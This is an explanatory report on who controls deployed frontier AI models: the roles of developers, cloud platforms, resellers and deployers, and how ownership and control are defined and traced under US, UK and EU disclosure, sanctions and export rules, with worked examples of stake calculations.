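# Reporting who controls deployed frontier AI models, from owners to licensees and resellers

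## The firms between a frontier model and its users

Control reporting means disclosing to a regulator, a business partner or the public who has power over a company or over something it runs, which in frontier AI is a model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. California and New York law set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations. Many people use such a model without dealing with the developer, the firm that trained it. Companies between the developer and these users host the model, sell access to it or build products on it, and several of them can change how it behaves or switch it off for a given user.

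Control here means the power to direct what a firm does or how a deployed model runs, whether that power comes from shares, a contract or another source. It does not include technical methods for restraining an AI system. Statutes define control more narrowly, and their definitions differ. A chain of control is the series of links from a deployed model to the people who can direct its use.

### One request, followed to the model

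Suppose a traveller types a complaint about a cancelled flight into an airline's chat window. The airline is the deployer, the firm that uses a model in its own product. Its software adds standing instructions that the traveller never sees, such as which refunds to offer and what to refuse. It then sends the complaint and instructions through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model on someone else's computers.

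The airline may have no account with the developer or with a large cloud company. It may have bought access from a reseller, a firm that buys access to a model and sells it on, with or without the developer's permission. Snowflake, a data platform, has a similar role. As an OpenAI launch partner, it offers its customers GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's frontier models, inside its own service.

The next firm in the chain is a cloud platform, which rents out computers and, increasingly, the models that run on them. Google Cloud describes how this works for Claude, Anthropic's model family. The customer's software signs in with Google credentials, and a "global" endpoint sends the request to a region with spare capacity, so a call can move from a crowded region in the central United States to one in western Europe. Machines there run the model weights, the numbers learned in training, and the answer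 returns by the same route. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which draws on Anthropic's stock-market filing.

A cloud platform that runs someone else's model is usually a licensee, meaning a firm with a contractual right to hold, modify or serve it. What each firm in the chain can ordinarily do looks roughly like this:

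| Firm | Weights | Changes to the model | Standing instructions | Logs | Choice of customers | Cutting off access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Holds them | Retrains or replaces it | Sets general rules of use | Sees traffic on its own API; elsewhere it varies | Its own customers, sometimes a cloud's too | Direct customers; licensees as far as the contract allows |
| Cloud platform or other licensee | Runs or holds a copy | As the licence allows | Can add filters | Keeps some records | Account holders on its platform | Any account on its platform |
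| Reseller | None | Usually none | Can add to or rewrite them | Can record what passes through | Its own buyers | Any of its buyers |
| Deployer | None | Can tune some models with a cloud's tools | Writes them | Sees its own users' conversations | Its own users | Any of its users |

A firm's role alone does not settle every entry, including who keeps the logs. On OpenAI's own API, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and a customer who wants no retention needs its approval, according to the reference page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). When the same model runs on Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, customers need not share data with OpenAI, and AWS's operators cannot read prompts during processing, according to HKU SPACE's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, apparently a reprint of AWS's own text. AWS does keep traffic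 that its automatic abuse detection flags, for up to 30 days. An investigator who wants to know what someone asked Astra to do last week would therefore start with OpenAI if the person used OpenAI's API, and with AWS or the customer if they used Bedrock.

A firm also doesn't need a model's weights to alter it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), customers can fine-tune two of the smaller Gemini models on Google's platform, which means training them further on examples they choose. The resulting model can behave differently from the one Google tested, even though the deployer never holds a copy.

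Developers and cloud providers sometimes choose customers together. Google Cloud offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a select group of its customers, as part of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Microsoft first released Astra through a Limited Access Program on Foundry, its AI model platform, and OpenAI restricts its cybersecurity models on Bedrock to eligible AWS customers. If both firms have to approve a customer, either can refuse, so a report that names only one of them as controlling access is incomplete.

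### Links of ownership and links of contract

Ownership links run from each firm up to its shareholders, then to their shareholders, and end with people or a body such as a state or a trust. Contract links connect one firm to the next. For example, a developer licenses its model to a cloud provider, which sells access to a reseller, which sells it to a deployer. Either kind of link can give one party control over another, but a percentage alone does not show whether it does.

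Two bodies control Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, through shares that carry no economic rights, so a list of who owns what fraction of the company's value would leave out both. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company of the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors through a separate class of stock. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the number as four of seven. The filing also describes a class of shares with economic rights and almost no votes, held mainly by strategic business partners.

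Those partners may have more power through their contracts than through their shares. Before the listing, Amazon held an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic and Google held at least 6.6%, according to Bloomberg calculations carried by Hindustan Times. A shareholder register records these stakes but not that both companies also sell Claude. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

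An invented example shows what a report of only one kind leaves out. Alder trains a model, and Birch, a cloud company, runs it under licence. Cedar buys access from Birch and resells it. Dunmore Holdings owns 70% of Cedar's voting shares. Elmfield, a lender wholly owned by its two founders, uses Cedar's service to assess loan applications. Under Elmfield's contract with Cedar, Cedar writes the model's standing instructions and can close Elmfield's account.

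If a regulator asks Elmfield who owns it, Elmfield will correctly name two owners, but the regulator won't learn that Cedar writes the instructions. If the regulator asks for contracts instead, it will find Cedar, Birch and Alder but miss Dunmore, which can decide what the instructions contain because it can replace Cedar's board. Asking all four firms for their owners would reveal Dunmore, but the regulator would then have four separate ownership records, none of which connects Dunmore to a loan application at Elmfield. To make that connection, someone has to combine the ownership link between Dunmore and Cedar with the contract link between Cedar and Elmfield.

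### The routes in use

The developer's own API is the shortest route from a model to its users. The developer runs the model, signs the contract, sends the bill and knows the account holder, but may not know who the account holder is acting for.

Cloud marketplaces add a second firm, whose role varies even within one marketplace. Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* reports that Google Cloud sells Claude in a Google-managed form and, since October 2026, in an Anthropic-managed one. AWS customers have a similar choice. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* distinguishes Claude on Bedrock, where AWS is the data processor, from a newer service that offers Anthropic's own full platform with AWS sign-in and billing. A cloud company's invoice is therefore poor evidence of which firm operates the model.

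A licence that hands over weights gives the licensee more control, because the licensee can run the model without sending requests to the developer, and the developer can then restrict its use only through the contract. Microsoft is the most likely current example, but there is little public evidence. Microsoft advertises "Microsoft-hosted OpenAI models" in its catalogue, but this establishes only hosting, which a firm can do without any right to study or change the model. AI Tool Briefing's *OpenAI Ends Azure Exclusivity* claims that a licence to 2032 lets Microsoft build its own products on OpenAI's weights, but a trade blog is a weak source for the terms of a contract.

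Routing services forward each request to one of several models or hosts, depending on price, speed or availability. Two requests sent by the same user a minute apart can pass through different companies in different countries. A routing service can therefore list only the possible chains of companies in advance, and its logs are needed to tell which one a particular request took.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Fortune (2025) contrasts such models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemma, with Google's Gemini, which users can only query through an API. The developer of an open-weight model keeps no customer list, sees no logs of what people do with their copies and cannot cut anyone off. People can run some of these models without relying on another firm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model well short of the frontier, runs on a device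 with 16 GB of memory, according to Google Cloud's *OpenAI models*. Cloud companies also host open-weight models, and they do have a list of the customers who use them there.

Which developer sells through which cloud changed several times in 2026. In April OpenAI and Microsoft ended the exclusivity between OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud, though Microsoft stayed the primary partner, as described in Washington Technology's *OpenAI announces availability across cloud providers* (2026). A preview on Amazon's cloud followed within a day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). By September Astra was on general sale there, as AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced. On 21 October OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud too. That access began as an invite-only preview which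 barred production use, a restriction reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). For the three developers with the widest cloud sales, the position at the end of the year was as follows:

| Developer | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (GPT) | Yes | Preview, opened in October | Yes; Astra launched with limited access |
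| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, in two forms | Yes, in two forms | Yes |
| Google (Gemini) | No | Yes | No |

The two refusals in the bottom row are inferred from Morange's claim that Google Cloud is the only very large cloud with all three leading closed models. AWS and Microsoft both sell GPT and Claude, so the claim would be false if either also sold Gemini. Such claims go out of date quickly. When Claude came to Foundry, Microsoft called Azure the only cloud with both Claude and GPT, but by June 2026 AWS had both (InfoQ, 2026). In November, three of Meta's Muse models went on sale through Google Cloud, according to NDTV's *Sundar Pichai Welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's AI Models To Google Cloud* (2026). A register of these links that firms updated once a year would have been wrong for much of 2026.

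### What the reporting is for

People who want control reported want it for different reasons, and the reasons call for different facts.

One use of this reporting is to assign responsibility after harm. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still alter the outcome. It argues that different parties now hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and it calls for a named owner for every consequential decision. For a chain of firms, this would require a dated account of who could change or halt the model on the day of the harm, and of what they knew. Share registers provide little of this information. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that a record makes people answerable, but does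 not make them accountable unless it can lead to consequences.

Applying export and sanctions law requires knowing the end customer's identity, location and owners. Who wrote the standing instructions matters less than whether the law bars the buyer or a company behind the buyer. The developer often has difficulty finding this out, because a cloud provider and a reseller may stand between it and the customer.

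Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) addresses concerns about foreign influence. Companies from places where Anthropic does not sell, including China, were reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic argues that the law of the parent's home country can compel such a company to share data or help intelligence services wherever it operates. It now refuses customers that such owners control, including any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic competes with some of the firms it excludes, so its account of the danger is not disinterested. A seller applying a rule like this has to trace ownership through every layer and know which government can give orders to the firm at the top. Foreign shareholders of the developer itself can raise the same concern.

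Concentrated power is the hardest of these to see from any single report, because the evidence is the same name appearing in many chains. Large clouds are becoming the main commercial channels for frontier developers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud's Model Garden*. In its filing, Anthropic describes its cloud partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. To detect concentrated power, an authority would need records of ownership and contract links across the whole industry, searchable by controller, and some measure of how much business runs through each link.

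## How disclosure rules define control

Lawmakers define control in two ways. They can describe a kind of power and leave someone to judge who has it, or they can list specific tests and treat anyone who meets one as having control. Many disclosure rules combine the two by adding a general test to cover cases that the specific tests miss.

### Descriptions of power

Under Exchange Act Rule 12b-2, part of US securities law, control means having, directly or indirectly, the power to direct the "management and policies" of a person (a term that includes companies), or to make someone else direct them. The power can come from voting securities, a contract "or otherwise". Casemine, a legal database, reproduces this definition, and *Control Person*, a reference page on securities law, attributes the same wording to Rule 405 of the Securities Act.

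This definition sets no percentage threshold. It depends on having power, not using it, so a shareholder who could replace the management but never has may still be in control. It also doesn't limit control to one holder at a time. At Anthropic, the co-founders' company has most of the votes on general matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, so both could plausibly qualify.

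The US rule for reviewing foreign investment defines control in more detail. *§ 800.208 Control*, published in eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers the power to decide "important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone exercises it. That power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, proxy voting, a special share, contracts, or informal arrangements to act together. The rule lists examples of important matters, but power over similar matters not on the list can still amount to control.

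Both definitions concern power over a company. A cloud platform that decides which filters run on a developer's model has power over the model, but it may have no say in the developer's management or policies. A disclosure that correctly applies either definition could therefore leave out the firm that decides what a user's request returns.

### Lists of tests

Under US banking law, as the Federal Reserve Board sets it out, one company controls another if it holds 25% or more of any class of voting securities, controls in any manner the election of a majority of the directors, or exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies. The share register and voting agreements are usually enough to settle the first two tests, but they may not settle the third, which is a general description of power.

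The UK's Companies Act 2006 has a similar structure. It requires companies to identify each "person with significant control", who is someone that meets at least one of five conditions:

- holding more than 25% of the shares
- holding more than 25% of the votes
- having the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board
- having the right to exercise, or actually exercising, significant influence or control over the company
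- having significant influence or control over a trust or partnership that itself meets one of the other conditions

The fourth condition is the only open-ended one. It covers people who have a legal right to exercise influence and people who exercise it without that right, such as a founder who has sold all their shares but whose instructions the directors still follow.

The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, distinguishes control through ownership from "control via other means". It describes control as the ability to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions within the firm. The other means include power over board appointments or profit distribution, and veto rights attached to shares. Agreements, family relationships and nominees, who hold shares or posts on another person's behalf, can also give someone control.

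The longest list of ways to control a company is in the rules under the US Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law that requires certain companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). According to the text in eCFR, a beneficial owner is an individual who holds at least 25% of the ownership interests or exercises "substantial control". Individuals have substantial control if they serve as a senior officer, have authority to appoint or remove a senior officer or most of the board, direct or substantially influence important decisions, or have "any other form of substantial control". Important decisions include selling the main assets, approving the budget, choosing lines of business, and entering or ending significant contracts. An individual can exercise control through a board seat, a financing arrangement, a chain of intermediate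 companies, or any other contract or understanding.

The rules exempt some people who would otherwise qualify: nominees (though not the people they act for), employees below senior rank whose influence comes only from their jobs, and creditors whose rights serve only to secure repayment. The creditor exception could matter in an industry that borrows heavily. If a loan covenant lets a lender block a reseller's spending, the lender may have real influence over the reseller, but the individual behind the lender could still go unreported.

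### One firm's report

Suppose that Cedar, the invented reseller, is a small company formed outside the United States that has just registered to do business in a US state. Dunmore Holdings, a foreign company, owns 70% of Cedar's voting shares, and a US citizen in Chicago owns the other 30%. A Canadian who lives in Toronto owns all of Dunmore. Cedar's chief executive is a French citizen who lives in Paris.

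Cedar first checks whether it has to report. The rules exempt companies with registered securities, and also any company with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in US receipts. Many subsidiaries of exempt companies are exempt too. These exemptions predate the 2025 cuts, so even without the cuts the register would not have held reports from the listed cloud companies or a developer of Anthropic's size. Of the firms in the chain, it was most likely to cover small resellers.

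If no exemption applies, Cedar has to identify the individuals who own or control it. Since Dunmore is a company, Cedar asks Dunmore who its owner is. This step is more formal in the UK, where a company must write to anyone it has reasonable cause to believe is a controller. The recipient has a month to answer, and the company can restrict the shares of someone who ignores the request. Controllers who hear nothing from the company must notify it themselves.

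Cedar then has 30 days from notice of its registration to file its report. Cadwalader's *Redline of 31 CFR Part 1010* (2025), a marked-up copy of the amended rules, shows what the report must contain. Cedar must give its legal and trade names, its US address, its tax number and the places where it was formed and first registered. For each reportable owner, it must give a full name, date of birth, home address, the number of a passport or similar document, and an image of that document. It must also certify that the report is true, correct and complete.

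The report names the Canadian and the chief executive. It leaves out the investor in Chicago, whose stake is above the 25% threshold, because companies no longer have to report US persons. The form also has no entry for how each person controls the company, so an investigator would see two names but not that one of them can dismiss the other. The UK register records the nature of each person's control, which makes it more useful for tracing who can give orders to whom.

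Cedar must file an update within 30 days of any change in the reported facts, such as when Dunmore is sold or the chief executive changes home address. It does not have to file one when it switches to a different cloud company. Nor does it have to report a new contract that lets the cloud company rewrite Cedar's instructions to the model, unless the contract gives an individual substantial control over Cedar itself. If Cedar learns that a report was wrong when filed, it has 30 days to correct it.

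FinCEN's rules rely on Cedar's certification and on the law against wilfully false or incomplete reports. FinCEN can accept the report without anyone checking that the named people really control the company. The public cannot search the register, so a cloud company deciding whether to sell to Cedar could not look up its report. Pinner (2026), in *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*, describes the register as a resource for law enforcement agencies investigating shell companies. Anyone can read most of the UK register, including companies' declared controllers, while EU countries restricted access after the EU's highest court struck down general public access in 2022.

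Sometimes a company finds no owner or controller to report. The original US test made this rare, because a senior officer counts as a beneficial owner even without any shares. But since the 2025 change, a foreign company whose owners and officers are all US persons has no beneficial owner to report. A UK company that cannot name a controller must state that it has no registrable controller or has not yet identified one. The EU regulation requires a firm that has exhausted every means of identifying its beneficial owner to say so and give details of its senior managers. Those managers are listed because the firm could not identify an owner, so it would be a mistake to read them as the owners.

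### How reliable the registers are

Outside researchers can test the UK register because they can download it. For *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness and volunteer analysts from DataKind UK searched the data for suspicious entries and found more than 4,000 listed controllers under the age of two. They screened for implausible records, so their results can't give an error rate. The screen would have missed a false entry with a believable name and birth date, and some of the infants may really have held shares. The finding does show that filings entered the public record with little checking. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, also criticised the lack of verification in its 2018 evaluation of the UK.

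The UK has since tightened its checks. Companies House, the registrar, gained powers in March 2024 to query and reject filings. In November 2025 it began requiring new directors and controllers to verify their identity, with a year's transition for existing ones. These checks should remove invented people and make it harder to use a stranger's name. They won't expose someone who has verified their identity and agreed to stand in for another person, because the checks don't establish who controls the company. The transition ended only in November 2026, so there has been little time to measure the effect on accuracy.

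The available figures for the US register show how many reports companies filed, but they don't show whether those reports were accurate. The reporting duty took effect in 2024 and applied to nearly 33 million companies, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. By the time the Treasury exempted US companies, they had filed about 15 million reports, which is less than half the number required even if each came from a different company. This was hardly a fair test of compliance, though, because courts blocked and revived the duty several times around the first deadline.

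### The US Act after the exemptions

In March 2025 an interim rule exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, and foreign companies from reporting their American owners. The Treasury made both exemptions permanent in a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026, when it appeared in the Federal Register (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must still report their foreign owners unless another exemption applies.

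Few companies still have to report under the Corporate Transparency Act. The states now suing the Treasury say the number fell from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026). Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act* puts the number still covered at only a few thousand foreign businesses. The states have a reason to stress the size of the cut, but on either figure more than 99.9% of the companies no longer have to report.

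The remaining duty is also easy to escape. The states argue that a foreign company can do its American business through a US subsidiary, which doesn't have to report. If Cedar sold access through a new Delaware company and did not itself register in the United States, neither company would have to name the man in Toronto. The text in Cadwalader's redline also seems to let a report name an exempt company in place of an individual who counts as a beneficial owner only through an ownership interest in that company, and US companies are now exempt.

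The records already filed may disappear too. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that FinCEN would delete the information it holds on anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026) reports that FinCEN plans to finish by February 2027. Once the records are deleted, an investigator could no longer use them to find out who owned or controlled a US reseller in 2024.

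Two lawsuits seek to stop the deletion and overturn the exemptions. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon on 27 October 2026, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). They argue that Congress never authorised the Treasury to exempt nearly every company the Act was meant to cover. The top prosecutors of Hennepin County, Minnesota, and Pima County, Arizona, filed the other suit in Washington in November. Neither suit had changed reporting duties by December. The Act itself looks secure for now, because the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it and the Supreme Court declined on 5 October to hear two challenges. If the states win, US companies may have to report again.

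The two sides also disagree about what the register is worth. The Treasury says the exemptions save businesses billions of dollars a year and that indiscriminate collection would not give investigators highly valuable information. The county prosecutors reply that the government has to collect the data in advance because nobody knows which company will matter. Without a register, they say, investigators must subpoena one bank after another. Their point about timing is a good one, and it would also apply to harm done with a deployed model, because the company that resold access may have closed before anyone investigates. But in CBS News' account, neither side says how many cases the reports helped to solve.

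### New York's narrower law

New York is the only state with an ownership database modelled on the federal one, according to Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?*. Its LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies only to limited liability companies (LLCs), a common form for small businesses. Because the law borrows its definitions from the federal Act, its scope has narrowed. Baker McKenzie's *New York LLC Transparency Act* (2026) reports that on 31 December 2025 the state confirmed that the law covers only LLCs formed outside the United States and authorised to do business in New York.

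The legislature tried to prevent this in 2025 by passing a bill to separate the state's law from the federal one. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December, saying that more requirements for LLCs were not in New York's interest, according to Mondaq's *New York's LLC Beneficial Ownership Disclosure Law Is Now In Effect* (2026). Seward & Kissel's *Domestic LLCs Escape New York’s Transparency Act* notes that the state law may follow further changes to the federal one. A victory for the states in Oregon could therefore also widen New York's register, depending on how New York interprets its own statute.

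Covered LLCs that were already authorised in New York have until 31 December 2026 to file a disclosure or an attestation that they are exempt. Newer ones have 30 days. After the first filing, both groups report changes once a year. The filings are confidential. The state has not said which foreign companies count as LLCs, and Seward & Kissel note that many countries have no such legal form. If Cedar were an ordinary foreign corporation, it would have nothing to file in New York.

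### Breadth against certainty

With a fixed list, a firm knows in advance whether it has to report someone, but anyone who wants to stay off the register also knows what to avoid. Suppose a rule counted only large shareholdings and the power to appoint directors. The owner of Dunmore could sell most of his shares, give up his say over the board, and sign a contract under which Cedar needs his consent to its budget and to every change in its instructions to the model. He would meet neither test and still run much of the business. A rule based on a description of power would probably cover him, if someone found the contract and judged it correctly.

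Judging who controls a company can be slow and hard to predict. In US banking law, the meaning of "controlling influence" developed mainly through staff decisions on individual deals, often without public notice or comment, according to Mayer Brown's *US Federal Reserve Board Approves Final Rule Significantly Revising Control Rules* (2020). A bank's lawyers could not always tell from the statute how the Federal Reserve would treat an investment. The Board revised its control rules in 2020.

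Delaware, whose company law governs many large US firms, recently moved towards fixed tests. Laster (2026), in *How To Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, contrasts two lines of cases about whether a shareholder without a majority controls a company. In one, courts took a formal approach and regularly dismissed such claims at the outset. In the other, courts looked at how the company was run, weighed several sources of influence together and accepted that a smaller block of votes could be enough, so fewer cases ended early. After influential commentators attacked the second approach as novel, Delaware amended its statute to define a controlling stockholder in formal terms. Laster is a Delaware judge with a part in this debate. The cases concern shareholders' lawsuits rather than disclosure, but they show that the choice of definition can decide whether anyone examines the evidence of control.

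A description of control works best where an authority can demand the documents and decide for itself, as courts, bank supervisors and reviewers of foreign investment can. An ownership register relies on the company to apply the definition to itself. If Cedar's cloud supplier gained a veto over Cedar's budget, Cedar's lawyers would have to decide whether any individual behind that veto had "substantial influence" over important decisions. If they decided that nobody did, the report would not mention the veto, and FinCEN would have no reason to ask for the contract.

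## Ownership thresholds and how stakes are traced through layers of companies

An ownership test based on shares needs a minimum percentage and a rule for counting shares held through other companies. Laws differ on both, so the same investor can be an owner under one law but not another.

### What each percentage is for

The table gives the main thresholds. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs most export controls.

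| Threshold | Law | What crossing it leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 5% of a class of voting shares | US Exchange Act, section 13(d) | The holder of shares in a listed company must publish its name and stake |
| 20% or more | Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (2024) | An app with owners from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea can lose its US app stores and hosting |
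| More than 25% | UK Companies Act 2006 | The company must identify the holder on a public register |
| 25% or more | EU anti-money-laundering regulation (2024); rules under the US Corporate Transparency Act | The company must report the holder to a register |
| 50% or more | US sanctions; BIS's Affiliates Rule, suspended until 10 January 2027 | US sellers must stop dealing with the company, or need a licence to export to it |

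Someone with 5% of a large listed company can rarely control it but may have enough influence to win a board seat or prepare a takeover, and other investors want to know early. If the holder turns out to be harmless, a 5% disclosure rule has required only a filing. New York's rules for frontier AI developers use thresholds of 5% and 50%.

Registers with a 25% threshold are meant to identify the people behind a company, so their lists need to be short. At most three people can each hold more than 25% of a company, whereas up to nineteen can each hold more than 5%. In the UK, a holder of more than 25% can also block changes to a company's constitution, which require 75% of the votes cast.

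Sanctions and export rules do more harm to bystanders. If a government forbids trade with a company, the company's other shareholders, staff and customers are harmed even if they did nothing wrong. A 50% ownership threshold limits this harm to companies in which restricted parties own at least half.

The app law is an exception because a 20% stake can trigger a ban. It applies only to the apps of ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, and to others that the president names, so the low threshold affects few companies. Congress was also worried about what users see and who gets their data, and a minority investor that supplies the technology could affect both.

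The 50% line comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions. When OFAC blocks a person, Americans must freeze that person's property and stop dealing in it. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, summarised in the Federal Register (2025), the block extends to any entity that blocked persons own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has never named it. The block covers services as well as goods, so a US cloud company could not sell model access to a reseller half owned by a blocked person, even if a search of OFAC's sanctions list for the reseller's name found nothing.

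### Half, or more than half

Suppose a company on a US restricted list and an unlisted Japanese manufacturer each own half of a joint venture in Malaysia. A rule that applies at "50% or more" covers the venture, but one that applies at "more than 50%", the wording in Anthropic's sales policy, does not.

When two partners each own half of a company, neither can win an ordinary shareholders' vote alone, but each can block one. A threshold of "more than 50%" therefore suits a law aimed at people who can give a company orders, while "50% or more" also covers an owner with only a veto and half the profits. The wording also affects how much a restricted owner must sell to escape the rule. An owner with a bare majority can escape a "more than 50%" rule by selling down to exactly half, which preserves its veto, but to escape a "50% or more" rule it must go below half, which gives its partner the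 majority.

### Two ways to count

Most companies of any size have other companies among their shareholders. To find out how much of a reseller, R, belongs to an investor, X, someone has to trace the shares upwards. One method is to multiply:

1. List every path of shareholdings that leads from X to R.
2. Multiply the percentages along each path.
3. Add the results for all the paths.

The other method follows majorities:

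1. Start with the shares that X holds directly.
2. Treat any company in which X has a majority as X's own, along with everything it holds.
3. Repeat, using the combined holdings, until no further company qualifies.
4. Add up the stakes in R that X and these companies hold directly, counting each stake whole.

Multiplying the stakes at each layer gives the share of R's profits that would reach X if every company paid out all it earned. The majority method gives the votes in R that X can direct.

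The two methods can give very different results. Suppose X owns 51% of a holding company, H1, which owns 51% of H2, which owns 51% of R. Multiplying the stakes gives X 13.3% of R (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). The majority method attributes H2's whole 51% of R to X, because X holds a majority of H1 and H1 holds a majority of H2. The 51% figure describes X's power better here, because X can choose H1's directors, who can cast H1's votes at H2, and so on down to R.

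Now suppose X owns 49% of each of three companies, and each of these owns a third of R. Multiplication gives X a 49% stake in R, about 16.3% through each company. The majority method gives X no stake, because X has a majority in none of the three. Whether X has power over R depends on who owns the other 51% of each company. X may have very little power if one rival owns all of it, but may control all three companies, and therefore R, if it is spread among thousands of small investors who rarely vote.

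Both methods can miss an owner who has control. If X owns 49% of H and H owns 49% of R, multiplication gives X 24.0% of R, just under the registers' threshold, and the majority method gives X zero. X might still control both companies if the remaining shares are spread among many small shareholders. Only a general test of control, like those in UK and EU law, could cover X.

Multiplication also becomes harder when companies own shares in each other, because the ownership paths loop without end. Suppose X owns 80% of H, R owns the other 20% of H, and H owns 30% of R. Multiplying 80% by 30% gives X 24% of R. But R's stake in H sends some of R's profits back through H, and each trip round the loop adds 6% of the previous amount. The full sum is 24% divided by 0.94, or 25.5%, so X passes a 25% threshold only if the calculation includes the loop.

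### Which method each law uses

| Law | Method | X at the top of three 51% layers | X with 49% of three companies that own R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US securities filings | Follows the power to vote or sell shares | Must report 51% | Depends on whether X directs their votes |
| US app law | "Directly or indirectly", with no formula | 13.3% or 51% | 49% or nothing |
| UK register | Majority | A controller | Not a controller through shares |
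| EU regulation | Multiplication, combined with majority control | An owner through control | An owner with 49% |
| US sanctions | Whole stakes, from 50% up | R is blocked if X is | R is not blocked |

Under the UK Act, a person indirectly holds the shares held by any company at the bottom of a chain of majority stakes. If X has a majority stake in H1, and H1 has one in H2, X indirectly holds all of H2's shares in R, however small that holding is. A majority stake usually means most of the votes, but the right to appoint most of the board or a dominant influence also qualifies. If H2 is a UK company with its own entry in the register, R's entry names H2 instead of X, and the reader has to look up H2 and then H1 to find X.

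The EU regulation treats anyone who owns 25% or more of a company as a beneficial owner, multiplying stakes down each chain of ownership and adding the results across chains. It separately covers anyone who controls the company through majorities or other means, and it has a rule for chains that mix ownership and control. If X owns 51% of H and H owns 30% of R, multiplication gives X only 15.3% of R, but X is a beneficial owner because X controls H, which owns more than 25% of R. Someone who owns 30% of a company that controls R is also a beneficial owner of R, although the multiplied stake may be far below 25%. Of the laws in the table, this one is the hardest to avoid by rearranging shares, but applying it takes more work and more information about each layer.

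Rules under the US Corporate Transparency Act count interests that an individual owns or controls through intermediate companies, but don't say how to calculate them. The app law doesn't either, and the choice of method could decide a case. A Chinese investor at the top of the 51% chain has less than 20% of the app's owner if the stakes are multiplied, but well over 20% if each majority stake counts as full control. The law's separate test of direction or control would probably settle that dispute, though an investor with 25% of a company that owns 60% of the app's owner would be harder to classify.

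OFAC uses a version of the majority method in which a stake of exactly 50% is enough. The law firm Davis Polk works through it in *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025). If a blocked person owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C, then C is blocked, although only 25% of its value belongs to the blocked person. If the blocked person instead owns 49% of B and 40% of C directly, and B owns the other 60% of C, then C is not blocked. Multiplying the stakes held through B and adding the direct stake would give the blocked person 69.4% of C, but OFAC disregards B's stake because the blocked person owns less than 50% of B, and the direct 40% stake is below the threshold.

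This makes small changes in ownership near the threshold very important. In the three-company example, X's 49% stakes add nothing to the blocked share of R. If X bought one more percentage point of each company, all three would be blocked, and blocked companies would own 100% of R.

### The Affiliates Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other parties that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them some or all of the goods, software and technology that US export law covers. Until September 2025, the restrictions applied to the named company and to any branch in the same country that was not legally distinct from it. They did not apply to a subsidiary with its own legal identity unless BIS listed it too. BIS was concerned that listed companies could create new buyers faster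 than it could list them.

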